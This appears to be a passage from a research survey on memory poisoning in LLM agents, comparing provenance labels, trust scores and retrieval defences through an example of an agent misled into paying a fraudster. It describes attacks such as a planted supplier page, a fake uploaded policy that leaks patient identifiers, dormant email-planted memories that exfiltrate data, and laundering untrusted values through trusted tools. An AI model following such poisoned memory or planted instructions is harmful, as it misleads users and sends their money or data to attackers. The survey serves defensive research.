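Ouyang and Hou also tried a stricter default, which refuses any sensitive action based on an entry with no recorded parent. It blocked one of their four harmless workflows, in which the agent acted on a reminder the user had stored directly. Louck's stricter lineage rule cut the success rate of paraphrasing attacks from 78% to 0%, but tool-repetition attacks still succeeded 74% of the time, and the rule blocked every legitimate action whose provenance was unclear. The objection about tools seems stronger, because Ouyang and Hou's rule passes labels between memory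 entries but not through tool calls.

Louck's monitor also depends on knowing the inputs. If it failed to connect m3 with the web page, m3 would count as an ordinary agent note. Under the origin rule, such a note can't trigger a payment. But the decision procedure, read literally, checks only for untrusted entries, so it would let the payment through.

One advantage of MemLineage over Louck's monitor is that it sets rules for each argument of a tool call, so a payee may come from a trusted bill or the user's request but not from outside text. If an attacker's account number turns up and a trusted bill contains another, the system can substitute the trusted number and try again. Ouyang and Hou tested this on 13 actions that mixed trusted and untrusted context. A gate that refused whenever untrusted content was present completed none, while the rules for individual arguments completed nine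 and blocked the attacker's value in all 13. For Alder's invoice, substituting the trusted number would probably mean paying the real account without bothering the user. But if Alder had changed banks, it would send the money to the old account.

In Ouyang and Hou's main test, which used scripted attacks and no language model, MemLineage stopped all three types of attack. In a smaller test with a live model, GPT-5.3-codex, the attacker's action went through in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none of 20 with MemLineage. This is encouraging, but with so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

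### Labels that are wrong from the start

Louck acknowledges that the guarantee depends on labelling each channel correctly. The monitor would probably label the text from the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found as the user's and give it full authority. Louck's threat model excludes attackers who control the channel through which the user authorises actions, but a misleading link gives a company partial use of the user's input channel without a break-in.

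Trusted tools can also store untrusted content and later return it with a trusted label. Suppose the agent saves the fraudster's number in the accounting software and looks up Alder's record a month later. The lookup's only input is the name "Alder", which is not untrusted, so the number comes back labeled as trusted. As Louck describes the rule, values from a trusted tool need no confirmation. The requirement for two independent parties would apply only if the agent had also retrieved an untrusted entry with the same number.

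Louck tested what happens when the attacker controls some of the trusted parties. No attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled one party, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent ones. Requiring a third party's agreement brought this back to zero. Two parties that shared a data source got past a monitor that only counted parties, but not one that checked for shared sources.

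A user can also hide an untrusted origin by accident. The monitor checks actions but not answers, so untrusted memory can still bias what the agent tells people. If the user asks for Alder's account number, the agent may answer from m3 and show the web page as its source. If the user overlooks the source and types the number into a payment request, the number now comes from the user, and its web origin is hidden.

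### The uploaded policy and the blame that followed

Uploaded documents are hard to label because employees upload genuine policies by the same route an attacker would use. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that share a memory store and write company reports. The attacker uploads one document that reads like an ordinary company policy but calls for reports to include customer or patient identifiers, which privacy rules prohibit. The store does not record who supplied the document. In later sessions, the agents retrieve it as company knowledge and comply.

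The team tested 70 such documents. Two safety classifiers, one trained specifically to detect memory poisoning, flagged none of the documents at any stage, while two general-purpose classifiers flagged a minority. Sixty-five of the documents met the team's criteria for a working attack, and in 59 of those cases the agent cited the document as its authority when reasoning about what to include.

Ahad and colleagues then gave 64 of the resulting failures, all caused by the document, to three published methods for diagnosing agent failures. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. The paper's abstract mentions only the first result, which makes the methods look more uniformly wrong than they were. But none of them did well, and a company that relied on the first would retrain its model and leave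 the document in place.

The team calls this the Misattribution Gap, and proves that for any sequence of session logs from an agent with poisoned memory, a badly trained model with clean memory could have produced the same logs. This limits what people can learn by examining only the model and its behaviour. Someone who can change the memory can also remove entries one at a time and rerun the system. This method identified the responsible entry in 21 of 24 usable cases, with no false alarms in 14 harmless ones.

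The study also independently supports one of Louck's claims. FIDES, an information-flow system whose labels last only one session, lost the label in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. When Ahad and colleagues stored the label with the document and stripped instructions from anything labelled as external, they blocked 107 of the 110. But they concede that a summary can absorb the document's content and receive an internal label. m2 became m3 in the same way, and storing the label prevents this only if derived entries inherit it.

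### When too much becomes untrusted

Inheritance can also mark trusted content as untrusted. If next week's summary combines m4 with the delivery address in m5, the whole new entry is untrusted, including the address the user supplied, and so is any later summary that draws on it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this label creep. *APPA* (2026), another information-flow design, includes a proof that the label on an agent's whole run can only get worse or stay the same as the agent reads more, unless a separate step is allowed to raise it. That step can itself hide an untrusted origin if it returns a better label than the content deserves.

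Gregory and colleagues simulated how a restrictive label spreads among agents, without using a language model. Groups of 5 to 20 agents carried out tasks through tool calls, some of which introduced the label, and any agent exposed to it kept it. The label marks sensitive data, but an untrusted label would spread by the same rule. The label spread least when agents could pass information directly to one another. With five agents and four labelled calls out of 20, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points over the ideal arrangement. Giving the risky tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. But even the ideal arrangement left many calls affected, so they conclude that such systems need a safe way to remove labels.

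In *Trojan Hippo*, Das, Piet and colleagues (2026) measured how much usefulness a working email assistant loses under such a rule. In their attack, an email plants a memory that stays dormant until the user discusses something private, such as tax, and then makes the assistant send the details to the attacker. Their information-flow policy labels a whole session as tainted once the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and a tainted session can't send email. This reduced attack success from as much as 100% to zero with every type of memory and both models tested. However, the assistant could no longer read an email and reply to it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable store of past conversations, average success across seven kinds of task fell from 99% to 71% because two of the seven failed completely.

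Labelling individual values, as Louck does, should block less than labelling whole sessions. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the right level of detail as an open problem, because it's hard to tell which parts of its context a model used. Louck concedes a version of this problem, since the monitor has to identify which entries support the account number. One of the supporting studies did this by comparing text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the number. An agent might also assemble a number from fragments in several entries. Coarser labels block more legitimate work, but they don't depend on estimates of influence that an attacker can try to manipulate.

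*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the estimate by hiding untrusted memory from the main agent. A second model, which has no tools, searches the store and gives the main agent only a placeholder. Before the agent can read the account number in m2 or use it in a payment, a gate displays the exact number, its source and the user's original instruction, and the user or a checking model decides whether to accept it. Unconfirmed entries can therefore bias the agent's reasoning only through what the gate displays. Jiang and colleagues proved this, and also that every value reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or confirmed at the gate for that tool. They checked both proofs by computer for runs of any length, which goes beyond Louck's partly manual argument. No attack succeeded when they tested the system on *Trojan Hippo*.

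This approach either interrupts the user more often or relies on a checking model that can make mistakes. A confirmation also stays valid for the same value and tool, so if the user once accepts the fraudster's account number for payments, later payments to that account go through without further confirmation. Louck's single-use authorisation would require the user to confirm each payment.

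## Trust scores: what the number means and how it is computed

Labels such as "trusted" and "untrusted" put an entry at one of a few levels. Many memory systems use a trust score instead, a number attached to a source or an entry that affects whether the agent stores the entry, retrieves it or relies on it. A number can separate a supplier's long-established website from a page that appeared yesterday, and it can change as evidence comes in. But people use the word "trust" for at least three different quantities:

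- The reliability of a source, meaning how often its statements turn out to be right.
- The probability that an entry is true, given all the evidence.
- The authority of an entry, meaning what it is allowed to cause.

The website behind m2 has no track record with the firm, so its reliability is unknown and probably low. The purchasing agent wrote m3, and it might copy text correctly 99 times out of 100. But both entries contain the same account number, so the number in m3 is no more likely to be right than the number in m2. If the store scores m3 at 0.99 because the agent is reliable, that score measures how accurately the agent copies text rather than how likely the account number is to be right.

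Authority is separate from truth. If Alder confirmed the new number by phone, m2 would almost certainly be true, but the agent still wouldn't be entitled to send money until someone established that an invoice was due and that the user approved the payment.

Part of the confusion comes from access control, where trust has only this last meaning. In his slides on trust management, Jøsang (2009) says that a trusted user is an authorised user. The central rule of *Memory security best practices*, a guide from the agent-memory software company Zep, is that memory is "evidence for a decision" and not a permission or an authorisation to act. The model can propose a payment, but ordinary application code checks the user's permissions and takes sensitive values from an authenticated system of record. Under that rule, even if m3 had a score of 0.99, the money would still go to the account in the firm's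 supplier register.

Limiting the authority of retrieved entries can also contain the damage when a score is wrong. *Membrane* (2026) describes a memory that helps a safety filter decide which requests to refuse. An attacker with direct access to the store gave poisoned entries the highest possible retrieval weight, and they appeared in 3.5% to 9.2% of retrievals. Attacks on the filter succeeded at most 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% when the memory was clean. *Membrane* attributes the small size of this increase to the filter receiving the entries only as non-authoritative context.

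### Scoring a source by its record

The standard way to estimate a source's reliability comes from online marketplaces. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from an unknown probability $p$ that the source's next outcome will be good. Before any evidence, every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. After $r$ good outcomes and $s$ bad ones, Bayes' rule gives

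$$f(p \mid r, s) \propto p^r (1-p)^s$$

This is a Beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $s+1$. The score is its mean:

$$E[p] = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{r+1}(1-p)^s \, dp}{\int_0^1 p^r(1-p)^s \, dp} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

A new source scores 1/2, and a source with seven good outcomes and one bad outcome scores 8/10. The counts of good and bad outcomes needn't be whole numbers. A partly satisfactory outcome can add to both counts, and an operator can give large transactions more weight than trivial ones.

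Suppose a source behaves well 20 times and then badly 5 times. Its score is 21/22, or 0.95, after the good outcomes and 21/27, or 0.78, after the bad ones. The score is still high after five bad outcomes in a row because the formula doesn't account for the order of events.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the $i$-th of $n$ outcomes contributes $r_i$ and $s_i$, the counts become

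$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \lambda^{n-i}, \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \lambda^{n-i}$$

so the latest outcome counts in full and each earlier one counts a little less. Recomputing the example gives:

| Forgetting factor | Score after 20 good | Score after 5 more, all bad | Bad outcomes in a row needed to fall below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing forgotten) | 0.95 | 0.78 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 12 |
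| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 7 |

Faster forgetting has two drawbacks. It limits how high a consistently good source can score (about 0.86 when $\lambda = 0.8$), and it lets a source's score recover quickly after bad outcomes. Ten good outcomes after the five bad ones would bring the score in the last row back up to 0.81.

No choice of $\lambda$ helps much against someone who only needs to cheat once. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. A fraudster could do the same to the purchasing agent by running a website with accurate supplier details for a year and then changing one account number.

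### SuperLocalMemory

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, scores the agents that write to a shared store on a user's own computer. Each entry has four provenance fields: the agent that created it, the protocol it arrived through, the agent's trust score at the time of writing, and a list of later modifications. Every agent starts with a trust score $t$ of 1.0, and each signal about its behaviour changes the score by

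$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \frac{\delta}{1 + 0.01\,n}$$

where $n$ is the number of signals so far and $\delta$ is the size of the new one. A write that contradicts existing content has $\delta = -0.02$, an unusual burst of writes $-0.025$ and flagged content $-0.03$. Good signals are smaller, between $+0.01$ and $+0.02$. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete.

This rule is quite lenient. A new agent could make about 42 contradictory writes before the system blocked it. Assuming the score can't rise above 1, an agent that had first behaved well for 100 operations could make about 84, because each signal counts for less as the history grows.

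Bhardwaj tested a different rule, a Beta score that starts at 0.67. Each test scenario had ten simulated agents, which performed 200 operations each. Honest agents ended at about 0.95, and an agent that wrote false content throughout ended at 0.05. A "sleeper" agent that behaved normally for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content fell from 0.902 to 0.249. If good and bad operations had counted equally, 100 of each would have left its score at about 0.50, well above the cut-off. The sleeper's low final score therefore probably depends on giving bad operations more weight, as well as on the Beta formula.

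The test shows that the score falls when the system receives many correct signals of bad behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about whether a real system would receive those signals. m2 contradicts the account number the firm had on file, but so would a genuine notice that Alder had changed banks. An agent would likewise lose trust for correcting an old mistake.

The score also doesn't help with m3, because it rates the agent that writes an entry rather than the entry itself. The purchasing agent is honest, so m3 would enter the store with a high score. The first entries a sleeper writes after it starts behaving badly would also have high scores, since each entry keeps the score its writer had at the time. Bhardwaj notes that trust does not yet affect how the system ranks search results, so blocking an agent wouldn't move its earlier entries down in those results.

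### How a score affects retrieval

Retrieval can use a trust score as a threshold, excluding every entry below some value, or as a weight that changes the order of the entries but keeps them all. *Membrane*, for example, ranks its entries by multiplying similarity by trust.

Suppose the store also holds an older entry with Alder's real account number. With some made-up but plausible numbers, a search for where to send the payment might give:

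| Entry | Similarity | Trust | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real account number | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| m2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| m3, with the web page's score | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| m3, with the agent's score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Either method works if m3 inherits the web page's score. If m3 gets the agent's score, m3 passes any threshold that the real entry passes and ranks above that entry.

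Many systems also reduce trust as an entry ages. With a half-life of 30 days, a 90-day-old entry keeps one eighth of its score, so the real account number's score would fall from 0.90 to 0.11, while that of m3, written yesterday, would stay at about 0.88. Decay treats old entries the same whether they are true or false and, like ranking by date, favours an entry that a fraudster has just planted.

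Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, uses a form of decay that seems more sensible. The store holds a probability for each possible value of a fact, and these probabilities drift towards equality as time passes:

$$p_t(v) = \lambda^{\Delta t} \, p_0(v) + (1 - \lambda^{\Delta t}) \, \frac{1}{|V|}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of possible values and $\Delta t$ is the time since the last update. If the real account number started with probability 0.95 and the false one with 0.05, they would have 0.725 and 0.275 when $\lambda^{\Delta t}$ reached one half. The gap narrows, but the real number remains more probable. Singh has not tested this part of the system, because the benchmark never triggered it.

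### Thresholds that block too much or too little

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, 2026) combined a threshold, trust-weighted ranking and decay in an agent that answers questions about patient records. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to plant notes in the agent's memory telling it to use one patient's records in place of another's. A guard model scored each candidate entry from 0 to 1 by judging the agent's code and answer, and further checks adjusted the score. The team ran 101 attack queries twice, each time using one model as both agent and guard.

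With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, and none scored above 0.4. The memory contained no poisoned entries only because nothing was stored. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0, but 54 of those 82 were poisoned.

At least in the Gemini run, the main problem seems to have been wrong scores, although Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that thresholds need careful calibration. Every entry scored either 0.40 or less or exactly 1.0, so any cut-off in between would have given the same result, and no cut-off could have separated the 54 poisoned entries from the 28 harmless ones. The scores were wrong even though the checks could compare the agent's answers with the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital system wouldn't have. In the simulated retrieval, none of the 82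 entries fell below a threshold of 0.5, although the team had expected decay to weaken the poisoned ones over time.

In *MemPoison* (2026), undefended agents gave the attacker's intended response in 55% to 67% of cases, and a memory-sanitisation defence reduced this to 27%. With the defence, the rate ranged from 8% at the lowest of three difficulty levels to 37% at the highest.

### Scoring entries by agreement

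Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, argue that nobody can judge many poisoned entries in isolation. Their example is "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which sounds like reasonable advice until a phishing email arrives. Their system therefore compares entries with one another each time the agent receives a query:

1. It retrieves several related entries, four by default.
2. For each entry, the model writes out the reasoning that the entry would lead to, and the system reduces this to a chain of entities and relations.
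3. The system scores how far each chain diverges from the rest and drops entries whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. It saves the rejected chains in a separate store of "lessons". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with similar lessons and revises the plan if it finds any.

Without a defence, a published attack on a medical-records agent succeeded every time. A-MemGuard reduced the attack's end-to-end success rate to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the retrieval method, while a language model that audited entries one at a time left it between 72% and 100%. A-MemGuard also reduced the success rate of another attack, which works through ordinary-looking queries, from about 67% to about 25%. In one configuration, however, it lowered accuracy on harmless medical queries from 83% to 71%.

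Retrieving eight entries instead of two made this defence stronger, cutting end-to-end attack success from 42% to 4%. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues found the opposite in an undefended agent, where going from three retrieved entries to ten raised attack success from 6% to 38%. Retrieving more entries gives a poisoned one more chances to appear, but with a vote, the extra entries help to outvote it as long as most of them are not poisoned.

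Wei and colleagues state that assumption, but it doesn't hold for the purchasing agent. A search for Alder's account returns m2, m3 and m4, which all give the fraudster's number, and one entry with the real number. A-MemGuard would probably drop the real entry as an outlier and save the correct reasoning as a lesson in what to avoid. The method also can't make a comparison when only one entry is available. *MemForm* (2026), which tested an adapted version, skips the check in that case and doesn't count the entry as safe.

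### Counting one source many times

Suppose the agent reads the fraudster's page once and then restates it in eight notes. A Beta score that counts each note as a good outcome for the account number rises from 2/3 after the first note to 9/10 after the eighth.

Bayes' rule shows what went wrong. Suppose a page like this one is 1.5 times as likely to show a given number when the number is right as when it is wrong. Starting from even odds, reading the page raises the probability to 60%. If the eight notes were independent reports of the same quality, the odds would be $1.5^8 \approx 26$ to 1, or 96%. But the agent would have written the same notes whether the number was right or wrong, because it was only copying the page. Once the page is known, each note multiplies the odds by 1:

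$$\frac{P(\text{page, 8 notes} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{page, 8 notes} \mid \text{wrong})} = 1.5 \times 1^8 = 1.5$$

So the probability should stay at 60%. Jøsang and Ismail likewise require feedback in their system to be independent and counted only once.

Singh measured how repetition affects several ways of settling a conflict. In the simulation, four trusted observations support one value and an attacker on a low-trust channel repeats another. The figures are the share of trials in which the false value won:

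| Method | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Count the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust confident wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cap trust by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third row comes from a model that estimates reliability from phrasing. It gave hedged statements an average of 0.25 and confident false ones, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", an average of 0.96. Singh wrote the false statements, so this doesn't prove that a particular product would fail, but anyone who can write the text can choose confident words. The last row uses the lower of two numbers, one for the channel and one for the wording:

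$$r = \min(\text{provenance}, \text{content})$$

so confident wording can't raise an entry above its channel's limit.

The cap works because a report from a channel rated below 0.5 counts as evidence against the value it reports. With two possible values, a report of reliability $r$ multiplies the odds of the reported value by $r/(1-r)$. For a web page rated 0.2, this factor is 0.25, so each repetition makes the value less likely. That fits Singh's finding that the defence holds at any volume when the channel's rating is 0.5 or lower and fails above about 0.55. But the same rule makes a true correction from a low-rated channel count as evidence against itself. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Laundering the false reports through a trusted tool also brought attack success back to 100%, unless the system kept their original low rating.

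Singh's results suggest that scores matter only in some settings. On three ordinary conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, updating probabilities did no better than keeping the latest value, since people rarely contradicted themselves. On artificial scenarios built around conflicting statements of differing reliability, updating probabilities scored 100%, compared with 67% for keeping the latest value. In all of those scenarios, confident wording indicated the truth. When Singh reversed that link in a further set, updating probabilities scored 0%.

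### Detecting copied sources

Good lineage records can show that all eight notes lead back to one page, but they can't show that kind of link between three websites that the fraudster set up separately. The same difficulty arises when ordinary websites copy one another. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give the example of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs, a false report that spread across many sources.

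*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) infers copying between sources from the data alone. Its main insight is that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct values. Suppose two sources each get 20% of facts wrong, and each fact has ten equally likely wrong values. If the sources are independent, they give the same wrong value for only $0.2^2/10 = 0.4\%$ of facts. If one copies 80% of its values from the other, they do so for about 16% of facts, 40 times as many. Agreement on the right value rises only from 64% to 77%.

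Spotting shared mistakes requires knowing which values are true, and finding the true values requires knowing which sources copy, so the method works in rounds. In each round, it estimates which values are true, uses them to estimate how accurate each source is and which sources copy, and gives copied values less weight. It repeats this until the estimates settle.

This method needs sources that overlap on many facts. Three new websites that agree on a single account number provide almost nothing to compare, so the purchasing agent couldn't use it to tell copying from real agreement. The agent would do better with a rule like Louck's, which requires separately administered parties that the firm already trusts. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for coordinated attacks in the entries' metadata, where they argue such attacks are visible even if each text looks normal. *Before It Persists*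 describes a system that keeps observations as evidence and promotes them to beliefs only when they have enough support from independent sources and nothing conflicts with them.

### Subtracting for doubtful origin

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, use one score to decide what a small agent on a robot or phone should keep, share and accept from other agents. For an entry $m$ that takes up $b(m)$ bytes, the score is

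$$\rho(m) = \frac{\hat{V}(m) - \lambda \hat{H}(m)}{b(m)}$$

The value $\hat{V}$ combines how likely the agent is to retrieve the entry, how much it helps and how compactly it summarises the original experience. The harm $\hat{H}$ adds the risks that the entry is too specific to an unrelated task and that its origin is doubtful. The origin term goes up if the entry came from outside, reads like an instruction or has reinforced itself over several sessions. Repetition therefore counts against an entry, whereas it would raise a naive score. The weights in the origin term are fixed in advance, so there is no training process for an attacker to manipulate.

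The team tested this with small models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. On the main benchmark, with four poisoned entries per run, attacks succeeded 75% of the time when the agent kept every entry and never when it used the full score. Removing only the origin term from the score raised attack success back to 75% and left accuracy almost unchanged. On real hardware, with two robot arms and a hub sharing entries over a wireless link, attack success was 3% with the origin term and 62% to 64% without it. These results are good evidence that usefulness alone is a poor guide to safety, since attackers write poisoned entries to look useful.

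The origin term is reliable only if the entry's origin is labeled correctly. When attackers made poisoned entries look like the agent's own work, their success rate rose to up to 30% with fifteen such entries. When the purchasing agent writes m3, it makes the fraudster's content look like its own work, so 30% may be a better guide to its risk than 3%.

### Who supplies the feedback

A score can only be as good as the feedback that changes it. In Jøsang and Ismail's marketplace, the other party to each transaction provides the rating. Most scores for agent memory get their feedback from somewhere closer to the agent:

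| Score | What changes it | Where that comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SuperLocalMemory | Contradictions, bursts of writes, flagged content | Software that monitors the store |
| Patient-records agent | A judgement of the agent's code and answers, plus fixed checks | The same model as the agent, and the dataset's correct answers |
| A-MemGuard | Agreement between lines of reasoning | The agent's own model |
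| Singh's capped score | Confidence of the wording, up to a limit | Whoever wrote the text, with the limit set by channel |
| *Forget to Improve* | Consistency of the agent's answers, minus fixed penalties for origin | The agent, except for the penalties |

The last row reflects how Wu and colleagues' system measures helpfulness. The system has no access to correct answers, so it asks the agent the same question several times and treats an entry as helpful if it makes the answers agree more. Suppose the purchasing agent has only m3 to rely on when someone asks for Alder's account number. Without m3, its answers would vary or it would decline to answer. With m3, it gives the fraudster's number every time, so the system rates m3 as very helpful, and only the origin penalty counts against it.

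*MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, stores a verifier's assessment of each completed task alongside the memory and later uses that assessment to decide what to keep and retrieve. It outperformed the strongest earlier method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points on terminal and software tasks and by more on web tasks. How much the agent's own errors affect such a score depends on the verifier. A failed software test is evidence from outside the agent, but a second copy of the same model may well share the agent's mistakes.

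Even outside feedback can be late or misleading. If the purchasing agent pays the fraudster, the bank reports that the transfer went through, and a simple scoring system would count that as a good outcome for m4. The problem comes to light weeks later, when Alder asks why nobody has paid the invoice. By then the agent may have used m4 for several more payments, raising its score each time.

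## Why storing its own outputs can entrench an agent's errors

Suppose that, with no fraudster involved, the purchasing agent misstates m1 in its weekly summary, giving Alder's payment terms as 90 days instead of 30. The next week it reads both entries and may write another summary that says 90. After two months, the store might hold one entry with the right terms and eight with the wrong ones that the agent wrote itself.

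The argument that self-ingestion is dangerous in general has four premises:

1. The agent writes its conclusions into the store.
2. It later retrieves those conclusions and uses them as evidence.
3. Reading a false entry makes the agent more likely to assert the falsehood, and so to write it down again.
4. Correction from outside comes too slowly to keep up.

If all four hold, false entries can persist or multiply with no attacker. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), writes the memory update $U$, slightly simplified here, as

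$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the agent's input at step $t$, $a_t$ its action and $o_t$ the feedback. The action itself depends on what the agent retrieved from $M_t$, so a correction can only enter through $x_t$ or $o_t$.

### Where the argument can fail

Agents sometimes save mistaken conclusions. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules prohibit. When the system rejects the payment, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again. The paper calls this the Self-Confirmation Trap because the agent endorses its own error when it reflects.

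But saving a conclusion doesn't have to add another copy. According to the survey, $U$ also removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries in a well-designed system. Such a store would reduce the eight 90-day notes to one. The conflict between 30 and 90 would remain, though, and a rule of keeping the newest statement would resolve it in favour of 90. This objection therefore weakens the claim that errors multiply more than the claim that they persist. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between propagation, in which an existing error affects behaviour, and reproduction, in which that influence ends up in a new memory.

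Agents also don't always use what they retrieve. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents ignored or misinterpreted condensed lessons. Ignoring a memory seems more likely to protect an agent from bad advice than from false facts, because an agent can often complete a task without a stored tip but can't work out Alder's payment terms by itself. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) notes that an agent that uses a false record may store the resulting run and pass the error on to later tasks. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) calls the growing damage a contamination cascade.

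Reading a falsehood can lead an agent to repeat it even when the agent can work out the right answer. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. The agent recognised that the correct answer to a maths problem was 61, but doubled it anyway and answered 122. The researchers generated this single case for illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A model can also reject an entry that conflicts with its training or with other entries, so the risk depends on how often it copies entries instead.

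The premise that correction is slow depends most on the task. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a mainly conceptual paper, argues that feedback often arrives after the agent's context has moved on, and that nothing guarantees a correction will carry over to the next session. The 90-day error and a payment to the fraudster would both go unnoticed until an invoice was overdue. But if the agent got one digit of an account number wrong, the bank's check digits would often catch the mistake at once.

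*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports evidence both for and against the idea that stored outputs entrench errors. In one set of logs, an agent wrote about a tomato and a microwave after 14 attempts at a task that involved a mug and a coffee machine, although the simulator restated the correct task every time. Memories got stuck less often when software tests identified the exact failure. However, wiping the memory let the agent solve only 2 of the 16 household tasks on which it had got stuck, so memory was rarely the only obstacle. The logs also came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now a very old model.

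Whether an error takes hold therefore depends on how often the agent repeats falsehoods and how often true information reaches the store.

### Measuring the loop

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured this in a very simple version of the loop. (They are not the team behind *HaluMem*.) Each store concerns one invented fact, such as the quarterly revenue of a company that doesn't exist. The false value differs from the true one by a single digit, so it looks plausible, and the model can't have learned the right value in training. The main test works as follows:

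1. The store starts with 10 entries, of which 9 are false.
2. Software picks 8 entries at random and shows them to the model.
3. The model answers a plain question about the fact, with no warning that some entries may be wrong.
4. The software adds the answer to the store as a new entry.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat 150 times, and the software never deletes anything.

Let $f$ be the fraction of entries that are false. It starts at 0.9. The first read leaves out two of the ten entries, so it misses the only true one 20% of the time. If the model then writes the falsehood, $f$ rises to 10/11, or 91%. If it writes the truth, $f$ falls to 9/11, or 82%. The original true entry always stays, so $f$ can never reach 1. After 150 steps the store holds 160 entries, so $f$ can be at most 159/160, or 99.4%.

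The central quantity is the copy function $\gamma(\varphi)$, the probability that the agent asserts a falsehood when a fraction $\varphi$ of the entries it has just read are false. Chen and colleagues measured it, rather than choosing a formula, by counting how often each model asserted a falsehood after reading each number of false entries from zero to eight. The last column below gives the share of runs that ended in "capture", meaning that more than half the store was false.

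| Model | 2 of 8 false | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Runs captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 68% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 13% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 6% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 73% |
| Ministral 8B | 4% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma usually gave a false answer when only one of the eight entries it read was true, but nearly always gave the true answer when two were, so the first write matters a lot. If it is true, the store has two true entries out of 11, and the next read includes both 51% of the time. If it is false, the store still has only one true entry, so the next read can't include two. At Gemma's average rates, the second write has about a 49% chance of being true after a true first write and 5% after a false one.

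Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two Gemma runs. Both started with the same mix of entries, and the first read in each contained seven false entries and one true one. After that read, Gemma wrote the truth in one run and went on to write it in 148 of the 150 steps. In the other run, it wrote the falsehood and never wrote the truth.

### What the drift equation does and doesn't explain

Suppose the store has $n$ entries, of which $nf$ are false. One write adds an entry, which is false with some probability $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$, the average of the copy function over the sets of eight entries that the agent might read. The expected change in the false share is then $(\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) - f)/(n+1)$. Chen and colleagues write this, approximately, as a drift equation:

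$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) - f}{n}$$

The false share tends to rise if the agent writes falsehoods more often than they already occur in the store, and to fall otherwise. Each write also matters less as $n$ grows. It is tempting to draw three further conclusions from this equation, but Chen and colleagues' own data refute all three:

- The direction of drift at the start does not settle where a run will end. For four of the five models, the equation gives a downward drift at $f = 0.9$, yet many of their runs ended in capture.
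- The shrinking steps do not explain why runs are decided so early. In 12 of the first 15 runs, whether $f$ was above or below its starting value after two steps already matched the final outcome. But the steps are large enough that $f$ could in principle reach either extreme from anywhere during the first 49 steps.
- A larger starting store does not make outcomes more alike. If successive writes were independent, starting with 80 entries instead of 10 should have reduced the spread of outcomes for a given model by a factor of 2.83. It fell by a factor of only 1.07.

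The equation is still right about the average effect of a single write, but its treatment of retrieval may contribute to the first failure. It treats the eight retrieved entries as independent draws, which would often include two or more true entries. That is impossible when the store holds only one. With Gemma's rates from the table, independent draws would give an 80% chance that the first write is false, so the share of false entries would tend to fall. Drawing 8 of the 10 entries without repeats, as actually happens, raises that chance to 94%, which implies a slight upward drift.

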